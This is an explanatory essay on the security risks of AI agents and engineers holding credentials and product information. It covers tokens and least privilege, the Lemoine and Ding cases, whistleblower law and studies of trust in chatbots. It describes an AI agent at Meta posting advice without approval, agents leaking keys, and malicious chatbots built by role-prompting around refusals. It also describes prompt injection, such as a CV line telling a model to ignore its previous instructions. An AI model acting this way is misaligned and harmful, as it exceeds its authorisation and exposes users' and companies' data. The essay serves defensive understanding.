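# Security risks of giving AI systems and their engineers access to credentials and product information

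## Credentials, product information and who can reach them

An organisation takes on a security risk when it gives an AI system, or the engineers who build and use one, access to its credentials and product information. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to its computer systems. Product information is unpublished information about what it makes, including source code, designs, unreleased features, the outputs of unreleased AI models, and plans. Staff need some of both to do their jobs, and increasingly so do the AI tools they use. Staff and AI tools can each leak this material by accident, on purpose, or because an outsider tricked them.

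A software engineer at a company that sells booking software to clinics might be able to change code in the company's repository, the shared store that holds its source code and every past version of it. She might also be able to look up records in the customer database and open the designs and test builds of a product due to launch next year. The harm a leak does to her employer depends on which of these it exposes and what a stranger could do with it.

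### Passwords, keys and tokens

Security writers disagree about what counts as a credential. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, limits the term to a record that ties a person's identity to whatever they log in with. Google Cloud tells its customers that "Tokens are not credentials", because a token only shows that the caller produced proper credentials earlier. A broader definition is better for thinking about leaks, because a thief with a working token can get in. In this broader sense, a credential, or secret, is any password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter or act.

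A password is a string of characters that a person memorises and types to show who they are. The engineer uses one each morning. Her company probably also asks for a second proof, such as a code from her phone, so a stolen password alone may not open her account.

Programs have to identify themselves too. An API (application programming interface) lets one program ask another for data or work, and an API key is a long string that the calling program sends with its request. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, the key identifies the project making the call, whereas an authentication token identifies the person using the project. When the booking software sends text-message reminders through an outside service, that service receives the company's key but no information about which employee wrote the code. Anyone else who obtains the key can send messages at the company's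 expense, unless the company has restricted it. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers limit a key to a range of network addresses.

OAuth is a standard for letting one application into an account on another service. With it, an engineer can let a scheduling app read her work calendar without giving the app her password, which would let it do everything she can do for as long as the password lasted. The app asks for access, and she approves. Her approval is called a grant. The app exchanges the grant for a token at an authorisation server, then presents the token to the calendar service with each request. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specify that the token represents the grant's scope (the actions and data it permits) and its duration. The sample token in their standard expires after 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a "refresh" token that the app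 can exchange for new ones, so the app's access can last much longer than an hour.

Tokens of this kind are usually bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use exactly as the rightful holder can. Jones and Hardt add that the bearer need not prove possession of a cryptographic key, which would tie the token to its owner. The calendar service cannot tell a copied token from the original, and the code on the engineer's phone does not help, because she entered it before the service issued the token. The standard warns developers against putting tokens in web addresses, since servers are likely to log the full address. Anyone who has a copy of an unrestricted API key can likewise use it. If a credential leaks, the company can revoke it, which makes it stop working, and rotate it, which replaces it with a new one.

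### What the engineer may reach

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who or what may read or change a resource. It includes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined both terms in its glossary in 1975, and also distinguished permission to read from permission to write. Web services still report authentication and authorisation failures with different codes. Under the OAuth standard, a server should reply with error 401 to an expired or revoked token, and with error 403 to a valid token that lacks the necessary scope. An engineer's login proves her identity, but the company must decide separately whether she may delete a customer's record.

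The usual rule for granting access is least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the rule to users and to processes acting on their behalf, giving each the minimum access its task requires. An engineer should then be able to write only to the repositories her team maintains. She may never need real customer records, because invented ones are enough for a task like fixing a slow search. Companies often fall short of this. Narrow permissions mean more requests and more waiting, so people collect more access than they use and keep it when they change teams.

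A credential's reach is everything its holder can read, change or delete, either directly or by using what they find with it. This can be more than its scope covers, so judging a token by its scope can understate the danger. For example, a token scoped only to the code repository also gives access to the customer database if someone left the database password in a settings file there.

Product information needs different care from credentials. A company can revoke a stolen key within minutes of learning of the theft, but a competitor who has read the design of next year's product will still know it. Product information is also a wide category, and much of it is knowledge that people carry in their heads. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts among an organisation's insiders the developers who know the secrets of its products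 and anyone it entrusts with its future plans.

Companies use data classification, which sorts information by the harm that disclosure would do, to decide how carefully to protect each item. The engineer's employer might label its help pages public, its source code confidential and its customer records restricted, with the launch date confidential until launch day and public afterwards. The labels guide both staff and data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects or blocks confidential data leaving an organisation.

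### What changes when an AI tool arrives

If an engineer asks a chatbot why a function from an unreleased product crashes and pastes in the code, the code goes to whoever runs the chatbot. Access controls on the repository do not prevent this, because she is allowed to read the code.

The pasted code becomes part of the model's context, which is all the text available to the model while it works, including instructions, files, earlier messages and the results of tools it has run. A plain chatbot's context holds mostly what the user chose to put there. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, browsing or calling other services, adds much of the context itself. When the engineer asks it to fix the crash, it opens whichever files look relevant, perhaps including the settings file with the database password.

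An agent acts with the access that staff give it. If an engineer starts a coding agent on her laptop under her own login, it can typically do whatever she can do there. Her company may have chosen her permissions carefully, but nobody has chosen permissions for the agent. Six government cyber security agencies from five countries treat excessive access as a central concern in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Their everyday examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also point out that agents gather prompts, internal documents and API keys in one place, which makes them attractive targets. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would keep agents out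 of the engineer's repository altogether, but many software companies already use agents well beyond that limit.

An agent's context can also contain text from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do it. David C attributes this to how language models work. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a model only predicts the next token (here, a fragment of text) from all the text so far, and nothing inherent in that process distinguishes instructions from material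 to be read.

For an agent with real access, the result is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The term is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

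Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the user, because the compiler could not specify which one it was using for which file. His solution was to make users pass their permission along with the file, so that they could not pass a file they had no permission to use. David C doubts that a comparable solution exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may one day control any tool the model controls. On that assumption, the harm depends more on what the agent can access, which the company can limit, than on the model's judgement, which it cannot guarantee.

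The confusing order can also come from an insider who gives it openly. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. An employee with no IT privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.

### Why an insider need not mean harm

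That employee was malicious, but security practice would class them as an insider even if they were not. CISA defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and the threat as that person using this access or knowledge to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". This covers both someone who steals a design to take to a rival and someone who mistypes an email address and sends the rival a confidential document. Similarly, insider risk is possible harm, intended or not, from anyone or anything with authorised access.

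The reasons for leaving intent out are practical. A company can check what access it granted but mostly can't see people's motives, and a lost file is just as lost whatever the motive. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software vendor SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that malice, mistakes and hijacked accounts are very hard to tell apart when someone is using legitimate credentials. The same article mentions that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. The director had authorised access and, as far as anyone has suggested, no wish to harm the agency.

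Whether an AI agent can be an insider is less settled. CISA's definition covers people. When the agency revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, the new material on AI dealt with people using it to deceive employees, as SecureWorld noted, and did not treat agents as a risk in themselves. Booth and other security executives argued that agents should count as insiders, but their companies sell products for managing that sort of risk, so their view calls for some caution. The agencies behind the guidance on agents, including CISA, sell no such products, and they also warn that an attacker could exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access while it appears to work normally.

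In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that anyone or anything capable enough to be useful inside important systems will sometimes err or fall under an attacker's control, and that companies should build for both from the start (Nadella, 2026). He does not accuse the models of malice. Engineers can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to a particular piece of code, he writes, but they cannot yet do that with a model. He also thinks that a supplier's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility, and that having a second model watch the first is not enough, because the second may be opaque too. He therefore wants the controls over what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. The company would set the permissions and keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and an authorised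 person could always stop the model mid-task. Nadella repeated the case in Sydney that November and called for every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026).

Microsoft sells both AI models and the software that controls access to them, so the argument suits its business. It is still mostly right about permissions and records, but the comparison with an employee is weaker elsewhere. The fear of losing a job or being prosecuted restrains most people, and there is no obvious equivalent for a program. Few recruiters would obey an order hidden in a CV, but a model might. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that governance designed for humans does not always work for agents. Nadella's conclusion holds despite these differences, because a model that cannot reliably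 tell an instruction from a document needs limits it cannot change.

### How material gets out

Credentials and product information escape by five main routes, and the engineer's company is open to all of them.

1. A person discloses the material. The engineer might publish screenshots of the new product because she thinks the public ought to know about it, much as a Google engineer did in 2022 with transcripts of LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released. More likely, she pastes code into a chatbot that her employer has never reviewed. That is unapproved AI use, often called "shadow AI".
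2. A person acts on bad advice. She asks a chatbot why a colleague cannot open a file, it suggests making the whole storage folder public, and she does.
3. Someone breaks into a connected service. The scheduling app holds her calendar token along with those of its other users, and a thief who copies them from the app's servers can read all those calendars without attacking her company at all.
4. An agent errs, with no attacker involved. Her coding agent finds a key in a file and prints it in a log that half the company can read, or types a password into the wrong site. A vault, which stores credentials and supplies them to authorised requests without showing them to the requester, can keep the secret out of the agent's context in the first place.
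5. An outsider steers an agent. A customer files a bug report with a hidden line asking for the contents of the settings file, and the agent, which has every right to open that file, puts them in its reply.

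## When an engineer discloses an unreleased AI product

Blake Lemoine, the engineer who published transcripts of LaMDA in 2022, could talk to the chatbot because Google had assigned him to test it. LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was a system for generating chatbots that Google had described publicly but not released. Lemoine had joined Google in 2015 and worked in its Responsible AI organisation. He later told Futurism that in 2021 a safety team was checking LaMDA for a long list of possible problems to decide whether it was fit for use in products for the public. The team could find nobody to check for bias, so a vice-president asked Lemoine's manager for help.

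For one quarter, part of Lemoine's job was to take LaMDA through conversations and exercises, note anything prejudiced in its answers, and send his notes to the developers, who could then retrain the model. He was never on the team that built it. He said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) that he had never had access to the parts of the system that might show what was going on inside it.

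### From the assignment to the dismissal

Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, went beyond his assignment in some conversations, asking LaMDA about religion for his own "personal edification", and came to believe that it had a soul. He told colleagues this and says that a vice-president laughed at him. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) reports that he then looked for help outside the company to gather enough evidence to escalate the matter. He consulted Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI team whom the company had fired in 2021. MobileSyrup (2022) reports that his advisers also included US government employees.

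In April 2022 he shared a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" that included a transcript with Google's top executives. He wanted the company to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Deccan Herald reports that he told managers as senior as Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, that he believed LaMDA was a child of seven or eight. Google had ethicists and technologists review the claim, and they rejected it. Almost every AI researcher who commented after the story became public also rejected it.

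So far, only the outside consultations should trouble a security team. If a tester thinks he has found something serious, the company should want him to write it up and send it to the people in charge, even if he is wrong.

Then, sometime before June, Lemoine invited a lawyer to his home to talk with LaMDA, which gave someone outside Google access to an unreleased product. Lemoine insists that he didn't hire the lawyer. He says that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and then retained this one, and that he was "just the catalyst". *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his claim that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began filing papers, as well as Google's denial.

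Lemoine said that he gave documents to a US senator's office on June 5, claiming they were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Google put him on paid leave the next day, and its human resources department told him that he had broken the confidentiality policy. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that, besides leaked information, Google's reasons included his attempt to get the chatbot a lawyer and his conversations with members of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's allegedly unethical activities.

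Lemoine announced his leave in a blog post on June 6, as CNN reported, and published the transcript on June 11, the day the *Washington Post* ran his story. Several news reports reverse this order and present the leave as Google's response to the publication, and Live Science's *Google AI 'is sentient,' software engineer claims before being suspended* dates the leave to June 13. The disclosures that led to his suspension therefore came before the public one and, as far as anyone has reported, had reached only a small number of people. He had lost his access to LaMDA by the time he published the transcript, but he still had the text he had saved.

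Google dismissed Blake Lemoine on July 22. *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) first reported the decision. A Google spokesperson, in an email to Reuters carried by Cyprus Mail, regretted that Lemoine had chosen to "persistently violate" employment and data security policies "that include the need to safeguard product information".

### What left the company

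The transcript left Google in an edited form that BigDATAwire describes as "sewn-together snippets" of several conversations. Lemoine says he also gave papers to the senator's office, and whatever the lawyer learned from his session left the company too. The outputs of an unreleased model are product information, so Google described the breach accurately.

CNN, Reuters and NPR did not report that Lemoine leaked a password, key or token, or that anything he disclosed harmed a Google system. They also don't mention source code, customer records or a copy of the model. Google's public statements don't list what he passed on, so he could have leaked some of these things, but Google was defending an unpopular dismissal and would have had good reason to mention a stolen key.

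The disclosure probably did little harm to Google's competitive position. Google had already announced LaMDA and reported that its training data ran to 1.56 trillion words. The transcript showed rivals how fluent the system was in one tester's edited selection, but not how to build it. Google was hurt more by losing control of the public's first impression of the product, and it spent part of that summer explaining that the chatbot, which few people had been able to try, was not a person.

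Lemoine rejected the charge on the day he published. He wrote on Twitter that Google might call it sharing proprietary property, but he called it "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". This defence fails even if LaMDA was a coworker, because two engineers who discuss an unreleased product are having a confidential conversation, and neither may post it on a blog. Lemoine needed to argue that his duty to LaMDA outweighed his duty to Google, which depends on the claim of sentience that his evidence could not support. Still, his belief clearly affected what he felt free to disclose, and trust in a chatbot can make people less cautious in much more ordinary ways.

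In 2023 he told Futurism that the most sophisticated system he had used at Google took in images and sounds and had access to "essentially every API backend that Google had". A backend is the part of a service that runs on the company's own servers and holds its data. If he was right, an experimental model had very broad access to Google's systems, which would matter more to a security team than the transcript.

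Lemoine is the only source for this claim. *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world'* (Mollman, 2023) repeats it on his word alone. The same article quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the company's public chatbot, Bard, ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. That supports the existence of stronger internal systems but not the connections Lemoine described. Lemoine also didn't say what the system could do with its access. Permission to read a test copy of a service is very different from permission to change live data, and a tester who never saw the inside of LaMDA may not have known which the system had.

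### The engineer who copied the chip designs

In May 2022, a month before Lemoine's suspension, another Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, who had joined in 2019, began copying confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He copied more than 2,000 pages over about a year, according to TechSpot. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In the March 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that he pasted text from the files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

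While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese company called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents described replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In December 2023, shortly before he left Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

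The authorities arrested him in California in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to ten years in prison (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). By the time of his trial, he faced fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*).

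In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Chhabria found a lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

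Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. In their opening statement, they accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, they told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell what he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence to theft. The lawyers' distinction between company rules and criminal law is still sound, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule, and deserve to lose their job for it, without stealing anything.

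### Which controls would have caught them

Both engineers used access that Google had knowingly given them, so stronger passwords and login checks would have stopped neither.

Ding should have been the easier of the two to catch. Data-loss prevention software can flag or block uploads to a personal cloud account, and he made hundreds of them. Pasting text into a note removes the file name and classification label that such software may look for, but does not hide the data's destination or volume. According to the indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched the record it already had of his network activity and found uploads going back to May 2022. An alert on steady traffic to a personal account might have exposed him about eighteen months earlier. A closer review of what departing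 staff had copied would have come later but still been useful.

The same software would have done little to stop Lemoine, because a chat transcript is a few pages of ordinary English and anyone can photograph a screen. A time limit on his access might not have helped either. His bias testing lasted one quarter of 2021 and he was still talking to LaMDA in 2022, but a Google spokesperson said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had conversed with the system, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims*, so he might well have kept his access after the assignment ended. Restricting LaMDA to the office network would probably have prevented the lawyer's session, but it would have inconvenienced everyone who tested it from home. Lemoine could still have described what he had seen, even with both measures in place.

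Google had plenty of warning about Lemoine, who argued with managers, executives and human resources for months, whereas Ding concealed what he was doing. A review by someone Lemoine regarded as independent might have kept the dispute inside the company. It might also have failed, since he was certain of his conclusion and thought executives had rejected it because of their religious beliefs. But a review would have taken little effort to try. More surveillance has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because the alerts that catch an engineer copying chip designs for a start-up also catch one collecting evidence for a regulator.

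### When confidentiality meets a safety concern

Google's reasons for suspending Lemoine did not distinguish between letting an outsider use an unreleased product and talking to members of Congress about alleged misconduct. The first is a security matter, but a democracy has reason to protect the second, even when the person doing it is mistaken about much else. Lemoine was mistaken about LaMDA on any ordinary reading of the evidence, but his papers for the senator's office concerned religious discrimination, a separate complaint that showing LaMDA has no soul would not be enough to dismiss.

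Lemoine also had some reason to doubt that raising his concerns inside Google would work. Google had parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after disputes that involved a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google maintains that Gebru resigned.) One risk in the paper was that people would read meaning into a model's output where there was none, which most researchers think Lemoine did. Google said it had reviewed his claims extensively before rejecting them.

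In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found that they violated its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

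Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send the evaluator something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared as much. Without those, the case is poor evidence either that safety researchers are a leak risk or that OpenAI punished dissent. It does show that a vague rule can cause a lot of trouble when outside contact is part of the job.

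California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, limits what such rules can do. It forbids the developers it covers from making or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against those who report them. The conditions are fairly narrow:

- **Who:** employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
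- **What:** information that gives them reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- **To whom:** the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

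Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on any investigation.

Neither METR, which is a private body, nor a newspaper falls within that list. A safety researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator therefore needs the employer's permission or some other legal protection. SB 53 would not have protected Lemoine's disclosures about LaMDA even if it had existed in 2022, because a chatbot's supposed sentience is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

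An older federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is more relevant to his papers for the senator. It protects a person from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This arguably covers documents about discrimination given privately to a senator's office, but it does not cover a transcript posted on a public blog. The Act also does not generally protect an employee from being fired, because its immunity is only from liability for the disclosure.

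To avoid silencing safety reports, a confidentiality rule has to go further than these laws require. It should let employees in any role take a concern to a regulator, a law-enforcement body or a legislator without asking the company's permission first or telling it afterwards. They should also be able to show relevant documents to their own lawyer. The rule should protect anyone who had reasonable grounds for their concern, because most people will keep quiet if they are protected only once proved right. Employees also need someone inside the company to go to who does not answer to the manager they are complaining about. A company that works with an outside evaluator should write down in advance who may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and who settles doubtful cases. On Korbak's account, OpenAI needed that last provision most.

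Such a rule can still forbid a great deal. Google could have banned the lawyer's session with LaMDA and the public transcript while leaving Lemoine free to talk to Congress, and the rule would not have excused Ding's uploads. It can also ban sharing credentials almost without exception. An engineer who finds the password to a customer database in a file that anyone can open should report where the file is, but doesn't need to copy the password into the report.

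## How trust in a chatbot leads staff to expose data

The engineer at the booking-software company can open a customer database that her chatbot cannot. If she trusts the chatbot enough, that difference stops protecting the database, because she will use her own access in whatever way its answers suggest. Blake Lemoine is an extreme case of an employee acting for a chatbot, but the risk does not depend on anyone thinking that software has a soul. The argument has four steps:

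1. An employee has access that the chatbot lacks.
2. The employee comes to trust the chatbot.
3. Because of that trust, the employee checks its output less, or becomes more willing to do things for it.
4. The chatbot's output then steers what the employee does with their access.

The result is much like Hardy's confused deputy, except that a person, rather than a compiler, is led to misuse their access. The chatbot needs no permissions of its own, and its output may be wrong by accident or because an attacker tampered with it. Nearly every employee has some access that a chatbot lacks, so the argument depends on whether people trust chatbots more than they should and act differently as a result.

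Staff can trust a chatbot in several ways. They may treat it as a confidant and tell it things they would keep from others, or treat it as an adviser and do what it recommends. If they think it is a being with interests, they may act on its behalf, as Lemoine did when he invited a lawyer to meet LaMDA. A person can have one of these attitudes without the others. The engineer might follow a chatbot's advice on storage settings every day without telling it anything about herself.

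### What people tell a chatbot

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether someone could build a chatbot that gets users to reveal personal details. They recruited 502 adults online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve bots, each of which paired one of three openly available models with one of four sets of hidden instructions. The benign bots had ordinary instructions. The direct bots asked for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefits" bots answered the user's question before asking. The "reciprocal" bots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and assured users of confidentiality. The models would have refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, so the researchers told them to play an investigator or a detective. Participants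 learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious bot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of those who saw an ordinary form offering a more personalised chat in return for the same sort of information. The benign bots collected very little data, largely because they rarely asked for it. The study's test statistic implies that the bots' instructions explained about 44% of the variation in participants' rank by amount disclosed, which is a large effect.

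A thief would get more answers from a chatbot that asks bluntly, but more truthful answers from a pleasant one. The direct and user-benefits bots collected the most data, although participants trusted them less than the benign bots and thought them riskier. One participant complained of being "interrogated". The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, and 33 of those had talked to a direct or user-benefits bot. Only four had talked to a reciprocal bot, though it asked for personal data about as often, and participants trusted it as much as a benign one.

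Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested how a chatbot's description of itself affects people's comfort. Their 127 American participants chatted with a bot twice, about a day apart. The bot introduced itself to half of them as a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember it. One chat covered loneliness and relationships, the other hobbies and tastes. On the emotional questions, people rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.53 with the companion, but the difference was significant only when those questions came in the first session. Self-rated honesty and the length of answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent felt closer to the bot but wrote slightly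 less to it.

The extra half point of comfort did not measurably change what people typed. The researchers also logged every message from both groups, including those the stranger's script had promised to forget, though they did not read them. Participants could not check that promise, and users of commercial chatbots are mostly in the same position.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental-health support at least once a month. Seven believed that health-privacy rules protected their conversations, citing laws such as HIPAA, which binds US doctors and insurers but generally does not cover these chatbots. One assumed that the terms she had accepted included a therapist's promise of confidentiality. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how their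 data might be stored or used. Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants mistook the chatbots' human-like empathy for human-like accountability.

Thirteen of the 21 people interviewed worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders, and ten took precautions, such as leaving out names or asking the chatbot to treat them as a character in a book. Others thought precautions were pointless, or that the relief was worth the risk. A sample this small can show that a misconception exists, but not how common it is. Earlier research also found a link between trust and disclosure. According to Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, Sundar and Kim found in 2019 that the more people believed machines were more secure and trustworthy than humans, the more likely they were to disclose personal information to a machine.

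### From personal details to company secrets

None of these studies gave participants a secret that belonged to an employer. People are free to share their age and hobbies, but the engineer has agreed not to reveal next year's product and could lose her job for doing so. The fear of being judged, which leads some people to confide in a chatbot instead of a person, also matters less for source code, though a senior engineer might still rather ask a chatbot a basic question than ask her team. The 90% figure is therefore no guide to how many staff would reveal a product design.

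Participants in the Zhan study resisted questions that seemed irrelevant or abrupt, but minded much less when a question followed from what they had just said. At work, a chatbot's questions nearly always follow from the conversation. A coding assistant might ask for the error message, then the function, then the settings file, as a competent colleague would, and the settings file may hold the database password. Some participants also gave away details about friends and relatives. This is closer to the position of an employee sharing company data, because the information wasn't theirs to share.

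Users' mistakes about which protections apply to chatbots probably carry over to the workplace as well. An employee who assumes that her company's confidentiality agreement covers a chatbot she signed up for herself makes much the same mistake as the people who thought HIPAA covered their chatbots. Several participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study guarded their financial details more carefully than their feelings, because they could picture what a criminal would do with a card number. An engineer might likewise refuse to type a password into a chatbot but describe an unreleased feature to it at length.

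### Meta's two hours of exposure

The clearest case of an employee acting on an AI system's advice comes from Meta, in March 2026. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. For about two hours, engineers could access systems holding company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

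The exposure seems to have done little damage. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source as saying there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made the data public, and adds that this may have been luck.

Reports differ on what the agent did. The Information wrote that it triggered the alert by "taking action without approval". *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak* reports that the agent "took unauthorized actions" as well as providing a response, which suggests that it changed something. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) carries an AI-generated summary saying that the agent "acted without approval". It also identifies the tool as OpenClaw, whereas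 The Information described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. The only unauthorised act these accounts describe is posting the answer. A person then made the change that exposed the data. If that is right, barring the agent from changing Meta's systems would not have prevented the incident, but making it wait for approval before posting might have.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* quotes Nik Kairinos, whose company sells an AI safety platform, as saying that the agent needed no privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". This fits the reported facts, but nobody has reported what the employee was thinking. They may have trusted the agent, been in a hurry, or assumed that the engineer who ran it had read the answer first. They probably did not mistake the answer for a person's, because the post was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's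 *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Meta's internal report said that other, unspecified issues also contributed to the breach. If one employee's mistake could expose that much data, Meta had a problem with its access controls, whoever gave the advice. The incident is good evidence that an AI system's output can influence what employees do with their access, but weaker evidence that trust was the reason.

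### Why people follow bad advice

Experiments can separate trust from the other causes better than an incident report can. In the experiment closest to Meta's case, described in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues asked 15 people to set up a laptop for working from home with help from a security chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks each person attempted. For the last two, the researchers switched, without telling anyone, to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or leaving the disk unencrypted.

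Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they already knew. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because they already believed the chatbot's justification that one program might catch what another missed.

The study's design made participants more likely to obey the chatbot. They could not search the web, the instructions told them to base their choices on the chatbot's advice, and the laptop was a simulation with nothing of theirs on it. An employee who could search the web and had something to lose would probably do better than 12 failures out of 15. I would still expect familiarity to protect employees, but people tend to ask for advice on the things they know least about.

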